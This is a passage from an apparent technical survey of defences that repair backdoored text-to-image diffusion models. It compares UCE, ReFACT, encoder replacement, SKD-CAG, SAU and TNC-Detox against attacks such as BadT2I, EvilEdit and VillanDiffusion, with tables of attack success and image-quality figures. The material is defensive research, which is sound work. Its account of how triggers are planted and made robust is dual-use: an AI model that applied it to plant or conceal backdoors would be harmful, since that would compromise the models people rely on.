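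### Editing a layer of the text encoder

The other editor in T2IShield is *ReFACT*, which Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) developed to update facts in a model, such as who the Prince of Wales is. It changes one matrix in CLIP's text encoder, about 0.24% of the model's parameters, and leaves the U-Net unchanged.

Each layer of the encoder contains a small feed-forward network made of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. ReFACT treats the second matrix, $W$, as a memory in which an input vector (the key) retrieves an output vector (the value). These are not the keys and values of cross-attention. The edit stores a new value for the trigger's key in three steps:

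1. Put the trigger into several prompts, record the vector that reaches $W$ at the trigger's last token, and average the results. This is the key $k^*$.
2. Search by gradient descent for a value $v^*$ which, when inserted at that point, makes the encoder's final output for the trigger close to its output for the target text. The loss also keeps the result away from contrasting texts, such as the trigger's old meaning and some unrelated captions.
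3. Write the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^T}{(C^{-1}k^*)^Tk^*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text and serves much the same purpose as UCE's preservation list. The outputs for other keys change little if those keys have little in common with $k^*$, as measured through $C$. ReFACT needs the search in step 2 because several more layers process the value before the encoder's output, whereas UCE can calculate its target directly. In T2IShield, where the target text is the empty prompt, an edit took 63 seconds with ReFACT and 5 seconds with UCE.

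In the original experiments, FID went from 12.67 before an edit to about 12.5 after it, and the CLIP score fell by less than 0.1. The edits also affected related words, so changing "cat" changed "kitten" too. This is useful when correcting a fact but unwelcome when neutralising a trigger. Arad and colleagues also generated images from prompts that an edit should not have affected. On their own dataset, 95.4% of these images were still correct, compared with 99.4% for the unedited model. On an older dataset, the figures were 79.2% and 95.7%. Ninety edits in a row worked almost as well as single ones, which is encouraging for repairing models with many triggers.

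### Results on sixteen triggers

Zhongqi Wang and colleagues tested both editors on eight triggers planted with Rickrolling the Artist, which backdoors the text encoder, and eight planted with VillanDiffusion, which backdoors the U-Net. Each trigger appeared in 100 prompts. They measured ASR and used CLIP to measure how similar the repaired model's images were to normal images from prompts without the trigger. The table gives averages over each attack's eight triggers.

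| Attack | Repair | ASR | Similarity to normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | None | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Rickrolling the Artist | UCE | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Rickrolling the Artist | ReFACT | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion | None | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| VillanDiffusion | UCE | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| VillanDiffusion | ReFACT | 0.01 | 0.80 |

UCE scored as a perfect repair for Rickrolling the Artist on attack success rate (ASR), but it replaced the attacker's picture with a corrupted one, so its images were hardly closer to normal ones than those of the unrepaired model. ReFACT disabled nearly every trigger and restored normal-looking images.

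Zhongqi Wang and colleagues suggest that UCE struggles because triggers are often meaningless characters, which are harder to represent in cross-attention than in the text encoder. This may help explain the corrupted images, but it doesn't fit the ASR results. UCE disabled all eight single-character triggers but failed completely, with an ASR of 1.00, on "mignneko" and the ordinary words "coffee" and "kitty".

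Another possible explanation is that UCE acts after the trigger has already influenced other tokens. CLIP's encoder lets each token draw on the tokens before it, so every token after "coffee" may carry some trace of it by the time the text reaches cross-attention. UCE changes how cross-attention responds to the trigger's own embedding, which could leave those traces active. ReFACT edits the seventh of the encoder's twelve layers, early enough for the change to reach the later tokens too.

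Rickrolling the Artist poses a different problem for UCE. The backdoored encoder gives a triggered prompt nearly the same embedding as the target, so cross-attention receives nearly the same input for both, and $s$ in the formula above is close to 1 for the target. Neutralising the trigger in the cross-attention weights would also block legitimate requests for the target. UCE should be better suited to EvilEdit, which leaves the encoder clean and the trigger and target with distinct embeddings. But T2IShield's detector often misses EvilEdit's triggers, so the repairer would have to find the trigger another way.

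ReFACT succeeds against VillanDiffusion by editing the text encoder, although the backdoor is in the U-Net. The edit stops the trigger's signal from reaching the U-Net but doesn't remove the U-Net's learned response to it, so replacing the edited encoder with a standard copy restores the backdoor.

Zhongqi Wang and colleagues do not report clean FID for the repaired models. The closest evidence on ordinary prompts comes from the papers that introduced UCE and ReFACT, but the models in those papers had no backdoors, and the edited concepts were mostly familiar words and names.

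### Which triggers an edit can neutralise

Mapping a trigger to the empty prompt makes most sense when the trigger has no legitimate meaning, like an invisible character or a random string, because the user loses nothing if the model ignores it. The difficulty is making an edit precise enough to affect only that token, and ReFACT seems to do this much better than UCE.

When the trigger is an ordinary word, the repair can damage the model in a way that the similarity score doesn't measure. The normal images used for comparison come from prompts without the trigger, so a repaired model that ignores the word "coffee" would score well even if it could no longer draw a cup of coffee. Before accepting such a repair, it would be worth testing the model on prompts that ask for coffee.

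Trigger phrases are hard to edit safely even when the repairer knows the full phrase. For a concept with several tokens, UCE aligns only the last token with the last token of the new meaning. In "beautiful cat", that token is "cat". Its embedding includes some information from "beautiful", so it differs from the embedding of "cat" in other prompts, but the two are probably still similar. The edit can therefore spread to cats in general, as it did to the unlisted concept in the two-dimensional example. Adding "cat", "beautiful" and phrases such as "a small cat" to the preservation list should limit this. In "I like this photo.", the last token is a full stop, so a careless edit might affect any prompt that ends with one.

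Repairing an object-replacement backdoor requires choosing what the trigger should mean afterwards. Suppose that "beautiful cat" produces a zebra. Mapping the phrase to the empty prompt removes the zebra but doesn't restore the cat, so a user who asks for a beautiful cat may get an arbitrary image. *Backdoor Sentinel*, which also tests UCE and ReFACT against its own repair, similarly warns that blindly unlearning a link from "dog" to "zebra" can destroy the model's original concept of a dog. Erasing the concept of a zebra instead would remove the model's legitimate ability to draw zebras, and Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Not Forgotten* that the trigger often still works when UCE erases the target.

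However, neither editor requires the empty prompt as the trigger's new meaning. A repairer could map "beautiful cat" to "pretty cat", provided that the model still draws that phrase correctly. It probably does, because these backdoors tend to depend on the trigger's exact wording. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024), a model that drew a Chow Chow for "beautiful car" drew a car when the prompt was misspelled as "beautful car". Someone has to read the trigger and decide what it should mean, which is easy for "beautiful cat" but hard to automate. A synonym also wouldn't help if the attacker had damaged the original concept.

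### Restoring the original text encoder

When the backdoor is only in the text encoder, as with Rickrolling the Artist, replacing the encoder is much simpler than editing it. Stable Diffusion v1 uses a public CLIP encoder, so the repairer can download the original and swap it in. This requires no trigger, search or training, and it removes every backdoor in the encoder at once. Struppek and colleagues planted as many as 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger, and someone editing the weights would have to find and neutralise them one by one.

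Replacement also repairs damage that editing the trigger leaves behind. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) examined an encoder with a backdoor that turns images black and white. Even without the trigger, the model had become worse at producing black-and-white images on request, and "a black and white photo of a cat" came out in colour. For 120 prompts related to the target style, the encoder's embeddings were on average 9.4 times as far from the clean encoder's as they were for unrelated prompts. CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, fell by up to a third. When the target was a dog instead of a style, the ratio was only 1.5, and there was no significant overall drop in CLIP score.

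Chen and Zhu argue that neutralising the trigger can't fix this, because the edit barely changes the embeddings of prompts without the trigger. They suggest, but don't test, training the encoder to match a clean reference on varied prompts. If the clean reference is the original encoder and the suspect encoder has no useful changes, copying the original is easier and removes the damage completely.

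There appears to be no published test of repairing a model by replacing its backdoored text encoder with the original, and Struppek and colleagues don't include this among their possible countermeasures. If nothing else in the model has changed, the replacement restores exactly the original Stable Diffusion, with the same FID. A test would be more informative for a model whose U-Net someone has since fine-tuned together with the backdoored encoder. The attack keeps clean prompts' embeddings close to the original ones, so the U-Net should still work with the original encoder, but how much quality it would lose is unknown.

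The repairer also has to know that the encoder is at fault. Braun and colleagues found that summary statistics of the weights revealed backdoors in cross-attention more clearly than those in the text encoder. Comparing the encoder's weights directly with the public original is more sensitive because it reveals any change, but a change doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. Some people fine-tune the encoder for good reasons, such as teaching the model a new character, and replacing the encoder would discard that work. Training towards the clean encoder on prompts unrelated to the new character might preserve more of what the model learned, though the backdoor could survive if none of those prompts contained the trigger.

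## Unlearning a known trigger phrase by self-distillation

Editing the text encoder or the cross-attention matrices changes how a prompt reaches the U-Net. BadT2I spreads its backdoor over all the U-Net's weights, so it makes sense to retrain the U-Net itself until the trigger phrase has no effect. This training requires a correct image for every triggered prompt, which the backdoored model can usually generate from the same prompt without the trigger.

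*Sealing The Backdoor* repairs a backdoored model using self-knowledge distillation with cross-attention guidance (SKD-CAG). Distillation usually means training a small "student" network to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher". In SKD-CAG, the same backdoored model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives a clean prompt, and the student receives the same prompt with the trigger added.

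### The two losses

A training step works like this:

1. Take an ordinary caption, such as "a majestic castle on a hill", and a noisy latent image.
2. Run the U-Net with this caption. Record the predicted noise $P_{\text{teach}}$ and the cross-attention maps $M^n_{\text{teach}}$, one for each token $n$.
3. Add the trigger to the caption and run the U-Net again, recording $P_{\text{stud}}$ and $M^n_{\text{stud}}$.
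4. Update the U-Net's weights so that the student's outputs move towards the teacher's.

The first loss compares the noise predictions, which have width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ channels:

$$L_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(P_{\text{teach}}(i,j,k)-P_{\text{stud}}(i,j,k)\big)^2$$

The second compares the attention maps of the $N$ tokens, with $W$ and $H$ now the size of a map:

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{NWH}\sum_{n,i,j}\big(M^n_{\text{teach}}(i,j)-M^n_{\text{stud}}(i,j)\big)^2$$

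The total loss is $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha L_{\text{attn}}$. In a test with 50 prompts, the repair removed a patch backdoor from 97% of images at $\alpha=0.3$, 100% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.7. At $\alpha=1$, which leaves only the attention loss, it removed the backdoor from none of them. This makes sense because an attention map determines where a token acts but not what it contributes there, which depends on the value vectors. The repair therefore needs the noise loss, and the attention loss can only refine the result.

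The noise loss closely resembles an earlier one from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, in which Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) trained a model to respond to "Grumpy Cat", the name of one famous cat, as it responded to "cat". They also added the ordinary training loss on the "cat" prompts to preserve how the model depicted cats in general. SKD-CAG's published loss has no such term for clean prompts. Clean behaviour may well survive the training anyway, since each triggered prompt differs from a clean one only by the trigger, but *Sealing The Backdoor* reports no FID to confirm this.

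### What the trigger should attend to

The teacher's prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the trigger tokens have no teacher attention map to match. The researchers tried three substitutes. Gaussian noise scatters the trigger's attention over the whole image, and a black image reduces it to zero. The third substitute uses the maps of random words that replace the trigger in the clean prompt.

They tested all three on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two BadT2I backdoors, one that adds a patch in the top-left corner and one that turns the image black and white. Each SKD-CAG repair ran for 75 epochs. People then judged whether the patch or style was still there in images from 100 random triggered prompts. CLIP-IQA, the quality measure, uses CLIP to rate how good an image looks on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the prompt.

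| Repair | Patch removed | CLIP-IQA, patch model | Style removed | CLIP-IQA, style model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.6496 | – | 0.7016 |
| Noise loss only | 97% | 0.6932 | 90% | 0.7046 |
| SKD-CAG, Gaussian noise | 100% | 0.6891 | 85% | 0.7135 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.7071 | 93% | 0.7162 |
| SKD-CAG, random words | 45% | 0.6677 | 76% | 0.7117 |
| Concept erasure (ESD) | 20% | 0.5843 | 59% | 0.7139 |
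| Fine-tuning on clean images | 97% | 0.6735 | 81% | 0.6374 |

With 100 prompts, a difference of three points is three images, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The best attention target differed between the two backdoors, and each time it improved on the noise loss alone by three images. The black image came first or second in both tests, so it is a better choice for someone who doesn't know what the trigger produces.

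Attention maps that Zhai and colleagues published with the original attack suggest why the best target differs between the patch and style backdoors. In their patch model, the trigger's attention was concentrated on the patch, so scattering it would disrupt the backdoor. In their style model, it already covered the whole image, so scattering it further would change little, but reducing it to zero would still help. The random-word target did worse than no attention loss, perhaps because it trains the U-Net to keep attending to the trigger as if it were a meaningful word.

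The main evidence for the attention loss comes from sample images. Without this loss, the repaired model removed the patch but drew a noticeably different scene, whereas with it the image closely resembled the one from the model before the attack. Preserving the scene would be an advantage, but CLIP-IQA can't measure it because a different scene can look just as good, so LPIPS would have been a better test.

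The researchers also tried giving the attention loss more weight at the noisier steps, where the model lays out the image. Quality improved slightly, but traces of the backdoor remained.

The table gives no removal rate for the unrepaired models, which would be above zero because BadT2I doesn't always succeed. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, patches appeared on 88.5% to 98.8% of triggered prompts, and the black-and-white style on 75.7%. At those rates, an unrepaired model would have a removal rate of 1% to 12% for patches and 24% for the style. The 93% for the style backdoor is still a large improvement, but some of the lower figures in the table represent less improvement than they appear to.

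### Why concept erasure did so badly

The concept-erasure method in the table is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, designed it to remove things such as nudity or an artist's style, using only the name of the concept. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of images from the original model, and $c$ the concept. ESD aims for a new distribution in which an image becomes less likely the better it matches $c$:

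$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P^*(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P^*(x\mid c)/P^*(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla\log P^*(x)-\eta\big(\nabla\log P^*(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P^*(x)\big)$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction is a rescaled version of such a gradient, so one can turn this expression into a training target. When the prompt is $c$, the network under repair should predict

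$$\epsilon^*(x_t,t)-\eta\big[\epsilon^*(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon^*(x_t,t)\big]$$

where $\epsilon^*$ is a frozen copy of the original network, and the predictions without $c$ use an empty prompt. This is the guidance formula from ordinary sampling with its sign reversed, which is why Gandikota and colleagues call it negative guidance. Where sampling exaggerates what a prompt adds, ESD trains the model to do the opposite.

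Even in its intended use, ESD affects other concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues erased single object classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images on average, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the other objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. In their nudity tests, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

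A simplified calculation shows why negative guidance suits a trigger poorly. Suppose the trigger adds the same vector $d$ to the noise prediction whatever the rest of the prompt says. For the castle prompt with the trigger, self-distillation trains the model to match its prediction for the castle prompt alone, so the trigger's contribution becomes zero. ESD, given the trigger phrase as its concept, trains the model to match the empty prompt's prediction minus $\eta d$. With $\eta=1$, the trigger should then have an equally large effect in the opposite direction. ESD also trains on the phrase by itself, so its loss doesn't penalize the model for losing the castle.

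This could explain the blurred images in *Sealing The Backdoor*, but not why 80% of them still had the patch. The paper says only that ESD failed to target the backdoor and affected the whole image instead. One possibility is that what the network learned about the phrase alone carried over poorly to the phrase followed by a caption.

Training ESD for longer didn't help. It removed the patch from 9% of images after 200 epochs, 20% after 400 and 13% after 600. At the success rates Zhai and colleagues measured, this is hardly better than no repair. CLIP-IQA was between 0.58 and 0.59 at all three points, compared with 0.6496 for the unrepaired model, so most of the damage had happened by epoch 200.

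Other work on concept erasure has found similar problems. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace an erased concept with something unrelated and to disturb the layout of other images. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) speculates that negative guidance causes ESD's weak results on nudity.

Still, this comparison is limited evidence about ESD, because the description of the baseline gives neither $\eta$ nor which layers the researchers trained, and ESD's effects depend heavily on both. Training only the cross-attention layers confines the erasure mostly to prompts that name the concept, whereas training the other layers erases the concept more widely. ESD also did much better on the style backdoor, where it removed the style from 59% of images and CLIP-IQA rose slightly.

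### Fine-tuning on triggered prompts and clean images

A simpler repair pairs triggered captions with normal images and continues ordinary training. After 200 epochs, this removed the patch from 97% of images, the same share as the noise loss alone. It did less well on the style backdoor, removing the style from 81% of images while CLIP-IQA fell from 0.7016 to 0.6374.

This approach seems more practical than *Sealing The Backdoor* suggests. The paper calls it largely impractical because it requires the original, unpoisoned images, but Zhai and colleagues removed their patch backdoor in the same way using images and captions from a public collection. Someone repairing a backdoored model could also generate the images by giving it clean prompts. Kumari and colleagues did this in a variant of their method, using 1,000 generated images per concept.

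The advantage of self-distillation is its training target. Kumari and colleagues found that matching the model's own predictions took fewer steps and preserved related concepts better than training on the random noise in each example. As in Diff-Cleanse, the model's predictions are probably a steadier target than random noise.

### Spatial Attention Unlearning

The same group describes a different approach to known triggers. Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, try to find the part of the image that the trigger affects and replace only that part. Their method, SAU, has five steps:

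1. Generate images with and without the trigger, and average the latents of each group. Subtracting one average from the other cancels most of the variation between scenes and leaves the patch.
2. Turn the difference into a map of how strongly the trigger affects each location.
3. Compare the latents $h_p$ of a new triggered image with this map. Mark the most similar areas with a primary mask $m_p$, and a blurred, wider area with a secondary mask $m_s$.
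4. Blend in the latents $h_c$ of a clean image:

$$h=h_p(1-m_p)(1-m_s)+b\,m_p h_c+\tfrac{b}{2}\,m_s h_c$$

5. Blur the result slightly to hide the edges.

Here $b$ is the correction strength. Jha and colleagues report that SAU removed the patch from all of the more than 100 test images, with a CLIP-IQA of 0.7023. Their abstract calls this a CLIP score, which is a different measure. For the style backdoor, they report only partial success and give no figure. A style change affects the whole image, so there is no distinct area to replace.

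SKD-CAG changes the model's weights, but none of the published SAU steps do. SAU edits the latents as the model generates an image. Despite the word "unlearning" in its name, it defends against the backdoor without removing it from the model, as prompt screening does.

SAU also needs clean latents to blend in. If these come from the same prompt without the trigger, the clean image is already available, and it would be simpler to use that image or delete the trigger from the prompt. Where only the secondary mask applies, the blending formula replaces the triggered latents entirely with the clean ones scaled by $b/2$, although Jha and colleagues describe this as a gentler correction. With $b=1$, the latents in that area would have half their proper magnitude.

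### When the repairer knows only part of the phrase

SKD-CAG assumes that the repairer knows the trigger. To test whether knowing part of it is enough, the researchers backdoored a model with the phrase "New Trigger" and repaired it using only one of the two words, with Gaussian noise as the attention target. Training against "New" alone removed the patch from 99% of images, and training against "Trigger" alone removed it from 95%. The CLIP-IQA scores were 0.7045 and 0.6961, respectively, both slightly higher than with the full phrase.

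*Sealing The Backdoor* concludes from this that the method is effective in all practical scenarios, but the result probably depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Zhai and colleagues used the trigger "I love diffusion" and found that, after simple poisoning, some of its words were enough to produce the patch. They then trained the model to respond normally to incomplete triggers and to the full phrase in the wrong position. After that, only the complete phrase at the start of the prompt produced the patch.

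If a single word of the trigger phrase activates the backdoor, training against that word can remove it. If it doesn't, the student's noise prediction already matches the teacher's, so the noise loss is close to zero and training changes little. The high removal rates therefore suggest that "New" and "Trigger" each activated the backdoor at least partly. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *PEPPER*, note that a backdoor's effects can spread to neighbouring tokens in the text embedding space, which might also help when training uses only part of the phrase. EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" would be a harder test, since both words keep their normal meanings on their own.

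Repairing a model with a common word can also affect ordinary prompts. CLIP's tokeniser converts text to lowercase, so a model that learns to ignore "New" may also ignore "new" in "a new car". CLIP-IQA wouldn't detect this, because a picture of an old car can look equally good.

Recovering the whole phrase would be better. The defence in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* replaces the tokens of a suspicious prompt, one at a time, with words of little meaning. If the denoising process then looks much more normal, the replaced token is probably part of the trigger. This should work for phrases that T2IShield's halving search splits apart, as long as changing any one word disables the trigger. It may fail when one word is enough to activate the backdoor, because that word would keep the process looking abnormal when another is replaced.

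### When the prompt changes meaning without the trigger

SKD-CAG also assumes that removing the trigger doesn't change the prompt's meaning. This is true of BadT2I's usual trigger, an invisible zero-width space. If the trigger makes the model generate cats instead of dogs, the teacher receives "a dog" without the trigger and generates a dog, which is what the student should learn to do.

Removing the trigger from the teacher's prompt gives the student the wrong target when the trigger includes the name of the object. Removing "beautiful cat" from "a beautiful cat on a sofa" leaves the teacher with an empty sofa, and the student would learn to leave out the cat. *Backdoor Sentinel* warns about losing the original concept of a dog, and the same risk applies to SKD-CAG and SAU. The risk exists for triggers like EvilEdit's but not for invisible characters.

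Even with EvilEdit, the repairer could replace the phrase in the teacher's prompt with a synonym, as when editing the weights directly, instead of deleting it. *Sealing The Backdoor* doesn't test object replacement, so it's unknown how well this would work. The training captions should probably include related words, because Zhai and colleagues' dog-to-cat backdoor turned a "puppy" into a kitten even though "puppy" never appeared in the backdoor training.

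Unlearning is harder when the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed phrase. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives the example of a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. The attackers planted the backdoor using 11 wordings of a trigger, and it then responded to all 100 new wordings that GPT-5 wrote. Rephrasing the teacher's prompt would therefore activate the backdoor too. Leaving out part of the scene usually avoids this, but it changes what the user asked for. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the backdoor still appeared for 17.8% of prompts without the setting and 14.5% of those without the action. In those cases, the teacher would pass the attacker's target on to the student. Self-distillation can't work properly here unless the teacher is a separate, clean model.

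## Retraining only the denoising steps where the backdoor acts

A separate, clean model can draw the right picture for a triggered prompt even if nobody knows the trigger words, because it processes them as ordinary text. In *Backdoor Sentinel* (February 2026, later revised), Bingzheng Wang and colleagues use this idea to repair a backdoored model, training it only on the denoising steps where it behaves abnormally. They call the framework TNC-Defense, where TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, and its repair stage TNC-Detox.

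### Finding the steps to repair

With an ordinary prompt, the U-Net's noise prediction changes smoothly from one denoising step to the next, but a trigger can make it jump. Bingzheng Wang and colleagues measure the change as the mean squared error between predictions at neighbouring steps and compare it with the changes for 500 clean prompts. A step counts as abnormal if its change exceeds the clean average by a set margin, which ranges from 2.5 to 6 standard deviations depending on the step. The detector checks only the first 60% of the denoising process, and the repair window runs from the first step to the last abnormal one.

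In the experiments, the window was the first 20% of steps for BadT2I and the first 60% for EvilEdit and a DreamBooth backdoor. The detector's entire range is the first 60%, so it did not narrow the repair for those two attacks.

Ignoring the last 40% of steps seems safe for BadT2I. When Bingzheng Wang and colleagues trained the backdoor only on those steps, it never worked, but training it only on the first 60% gave an ASR of 100%. This fits the common view that early steps settle an image's content and layout while later ones refine its texture. The target in this test was a patch, and a target made mostly of fine texture might behave differently.

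It is less clear that BadT2I acts mainly in the first 20% of denoising steps. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* divided 50 steps into three stages and detected BadT2I most accurately in steps 16 to 30 and least accurately in steps 1 to 15, which include all of that first 20%. Both findings could hold if the trigger changes the image slightly early on and the effect becomes obvious only later. In that case, the best steps for detecting a backdoor may not be the best ones for repairing it.

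*SPARE* (2026), a method for unlearning ordinary concepts, finds the important steps more directly by switching to a different prompt partway through generation. Someone who knew the trigger could start with the triggered prompt, switch to a clean one, and see how early the target becomes fixed. TNC-Detox can't use this test because it doesn't assume a known trigger.

An attacker may also be able to choose when the backdoor acts. The noise-triggered attack in *TEMPO-Diffusion* acts only during a set range of denoising steps, and before that range the model behaves like a clean one. If a text-triggered attack acted only in the middle steps, retraining only the first 20% of steps would miss it.

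### Building the repair data from one prompt

The repair starts with a single prompt that the detector has flagged:

1. Ask a language model (DeepSeek-R1 in the experiments) to write 100 longer versions of the prompt. Each must contain the original word for word, with new objects or scenery before or after it.
2. For each version, generate one image with the reference model and one with the backdoored model.
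3. Pick a prompt with its two images, a random step $t$ from the repair window and a noise sample $\epsilon$. Add the same noise to both images.
4. Run the model under repair on both noisy images, using the full prompt each time.
5. Compute the two losses below and update the weights.
6. Return to step 3 until training has covered all 100 prompts. With two prompts per update, this takes 50 updates.

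The repair takes about three minutes on one A100 graphics card. Every version contains the entire flagged prompt, so it includes the trigger even if the trigger hasn't been identified. Self-distillation works only if the trigger is known, because the trigger has to be removed from the teacher's prompt.

The reference model also avoids the difficulty that self-distillation has with object replacement. Given a prompt containing "beautiful dog", it draws a dog, which is the right training target. In principle, the same approach should work when the trigger is a meaning instead of a phrase, though Bingzheng Wang and colleagues don't test that case.

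Adding text before the flagged prompt would switch off the version of BadT2I that responds only to a trigger at the start of the prompt. Both models would then draw ordinary images, leaving nothing to repair in that example.

A false alarm would be worse, because all 100 prompts would lack the trigger. The detector classified 91% to 94% of prompts correctly for BadT2I but only about 75% for EvilEdit and the DreamBooth backdoor. Starting from several flagged prompts would reduce this risk.

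### The regression and decoupling losses

Let $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{poison},t}$ be the noisy versions of the reference model's image and the backdoored model's image, and let $c$ be the prompt. The first loss is ordinary denoising regression on the reference image:

$$L_{\text{ref}}=\big\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c)-\epsilon\big\|^2$$

This trains the model to generate a normal image in response to a triggered prompt. The second loss is the cosine similarity between the model's two noise predictions:

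$$L_{\text{decouple}}=\cos\big(\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c),\ \hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{poison},t},t,c)\big)$$

The total loss is $L_{\text{ref}}+0.1\,L_{\text{decouple}}$. Both images contain the same noise, so a model that denoised both correctly would make the same prediction for each, and the cosine similarity between the two predictions would be 1. $L_{\text{ref}}$ keeps the prediction for the reference image close to $\epsilon$, so $L_{\text{decouple}}$ falls mainly when the model mispredicts the noise in the attacker's image. These errors make it harder for sampling to reach the target.

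The two losses conflict at the earliest steps. With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ that multiplies the image is only about 0.07 at the first step and 0.19 a fifth of the way through, so the two noisy images are almost identical. The model can hardly give them very different predictions without also getting the reference image wrong. Bingzheng Wang and colleagues expect the decoupling loss to reduce image quality somewhat, and this conflict may be part of the reason.

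Dropping the decoupling loss raised the average attack success rate over four attacks from 0.015 to 0.392, while clean FID barely changed (42.40 with the loss and 42.01 without it). The decoupling loss therefore accounts for much of the repair's success, at least in a run of only 50 updates.

### Results for four attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4

*Backdoor Sentinel* compares TNC-Detox with ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, and UCE, which edits the cross-attention matrices. The evaluation used 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts per attack. Each cell below gives the ASR followed by clean FID, which here measures the distance from images generated by a clean reference model, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, instead of from real photographs.

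| Attack and trigger | No repair | ReFACT | UCE | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 1.000, 39.27 | 0.005, 39.39 | 0.008, 128.50 | 0.000, 43.52 |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | 1.000, 41.19 | 0.745, 41.18 | 0.001, 46.67 | 0.000, 46.62 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful dog" | 0.468, 36.28 | 0.373, 36.76 | 0.006, 112.40 | 0.040, 44.36 |
| DreamBooth backdoor, dog toy | 0.929, 54.80 | 0.817, 54.75 | 0.914, 73.27 | 0.020, 35.11 |
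| Average | 0.849, 42.89 | 0.485, 43.02 | 0.232, 90.21 | 0.015, 42.40 |

ReFACT hardly affected ordinary images but disabled only the single-character trigger. For that trigger it is arguably the best of the three repairs, with an ASR of 0.005 and almost no change in clean FID. Bingzheng Wang and colleagues attribute its failure on the other triggers to their having several tokens. ReFACT makes its edit at the trigger's last token, so the rest of a phrase or sentence may still activate the backdoor.

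UCE disabled three of the four triggers but severely damaged the model in two of those cases. For the invisible character, Bingzheng Wang and colleagues give the same explanation as the T2IShield paper, that UCE can't precisely edit a token with no clear meaning. UCE did well on the sentence trigger, scoring almost the same as TNC-Detox.

For EvilEdit, they argue that UCE maps "beautiful dog" to an empty prompt, which leaves the model with nothing definite to draw. That would explain poor images from triggered prompts, but clean FID also tripled, and none of the clean prompts in this test mentioned dogs. The edit must have affected much more than the concept it was meant to change. A longer list of concepts to preserve might have limited the damage.

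UCE barely changed the ASR on the DreamBooth backdoor and raised clean FID by a third. DreamBooth adjusts the whole U-Net, so the link between trigger and target may not depend much on the matrices that UCE edits.

TNC-Detox was the only repair that worked against all four attacks. It lowered the average FID of images from triggered prompts from 106.07 to 47.99, making them much closer to normal images, while the other two repairs left it near 100. When Bingzheng Wang and colleagues put up to five copies of the invisible trigger in one prompt, no more than about 0.1% of images showed the patch.

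The average clean FID understates how much TNC-Detox reduced image quality. The average fell only because the DreamBooth model's score improved by 36%. Clean FID rose by 11% and 13% for the two BadT2I triggers and by 22% for EvilEdit. Across those three attacks, mean clean FID rose from 38.91 to 44.83 with TNC-Detox and to 39.11 with ReFACT.

In a test of the BadT2I model with the invisible trigger, a vision-language model judged whether images showed the artistic style requested in the prompt. After the repair, the success rate fell from 82% to 80% for Picasso and from 64% to 61% for ukiyo-e, a style of Japanese print. The rate for Van Gogh fell by a similarly small amount from 94%. These losses fit the modest rise in clean FID for the same attack.

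Bingzheng Wang and colleagues also tested their detector on VillanDiffusion, but their repair results don't include that attack. The clean prompts for EvilEdit excluded dogs, so clean FID can't show whether the repaired model still draws an ordinary dog correctly.

### How training length affects the result

For the sentence trigger, Bingzheng Wang and colleagues also ran the same repair over all denoising steps and varied the number of updates:

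| Steps trained | Updates | ASR | Clean FID | Triggered FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0.418 | 44.73 | 56.67 |
| All | 100 | 0.052 | 46.96 | 53.11 |
| All | 200 | 0.003 | 50.62 | 52.08 |
| First 20% | 50 | 0.000 | 46.62 | 49.63 |

Training on all steps also removes the backdoor, but it takes about four times as many updates and reduces image quality more. It may need more updates because, if training picks steps uniformly, only a fifth of the updates fall in the first 20% of the process. The three all-step runs would then include about 10, 20 and 40 such updates, compared with 50 in the windowed run. The ASR falls steadily as that number grows, as one would expect if these early updates account for most of the backdoor's removal. The remaining updates still change the model and probably cause much of the extra loss in quality.

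Training only within the window doesn't always preserve image quality better than training on all steps for the same number of updates. After 50 updates, all-step training had a better (lower) clean FID for both BadT2I triggers, the invisible character (43.15 against 43.52) and the sentence (44.73 against 46.62). Windowed training did better for the other two attacks. Bingzheng Wang and colleagues report elsewhere that clean FID gets worse as the window grows, which is hard to reconcile with the BadT2I figures. The window's more consistent advantage is that it removes the backdoor sooner, so training can stop earlier.

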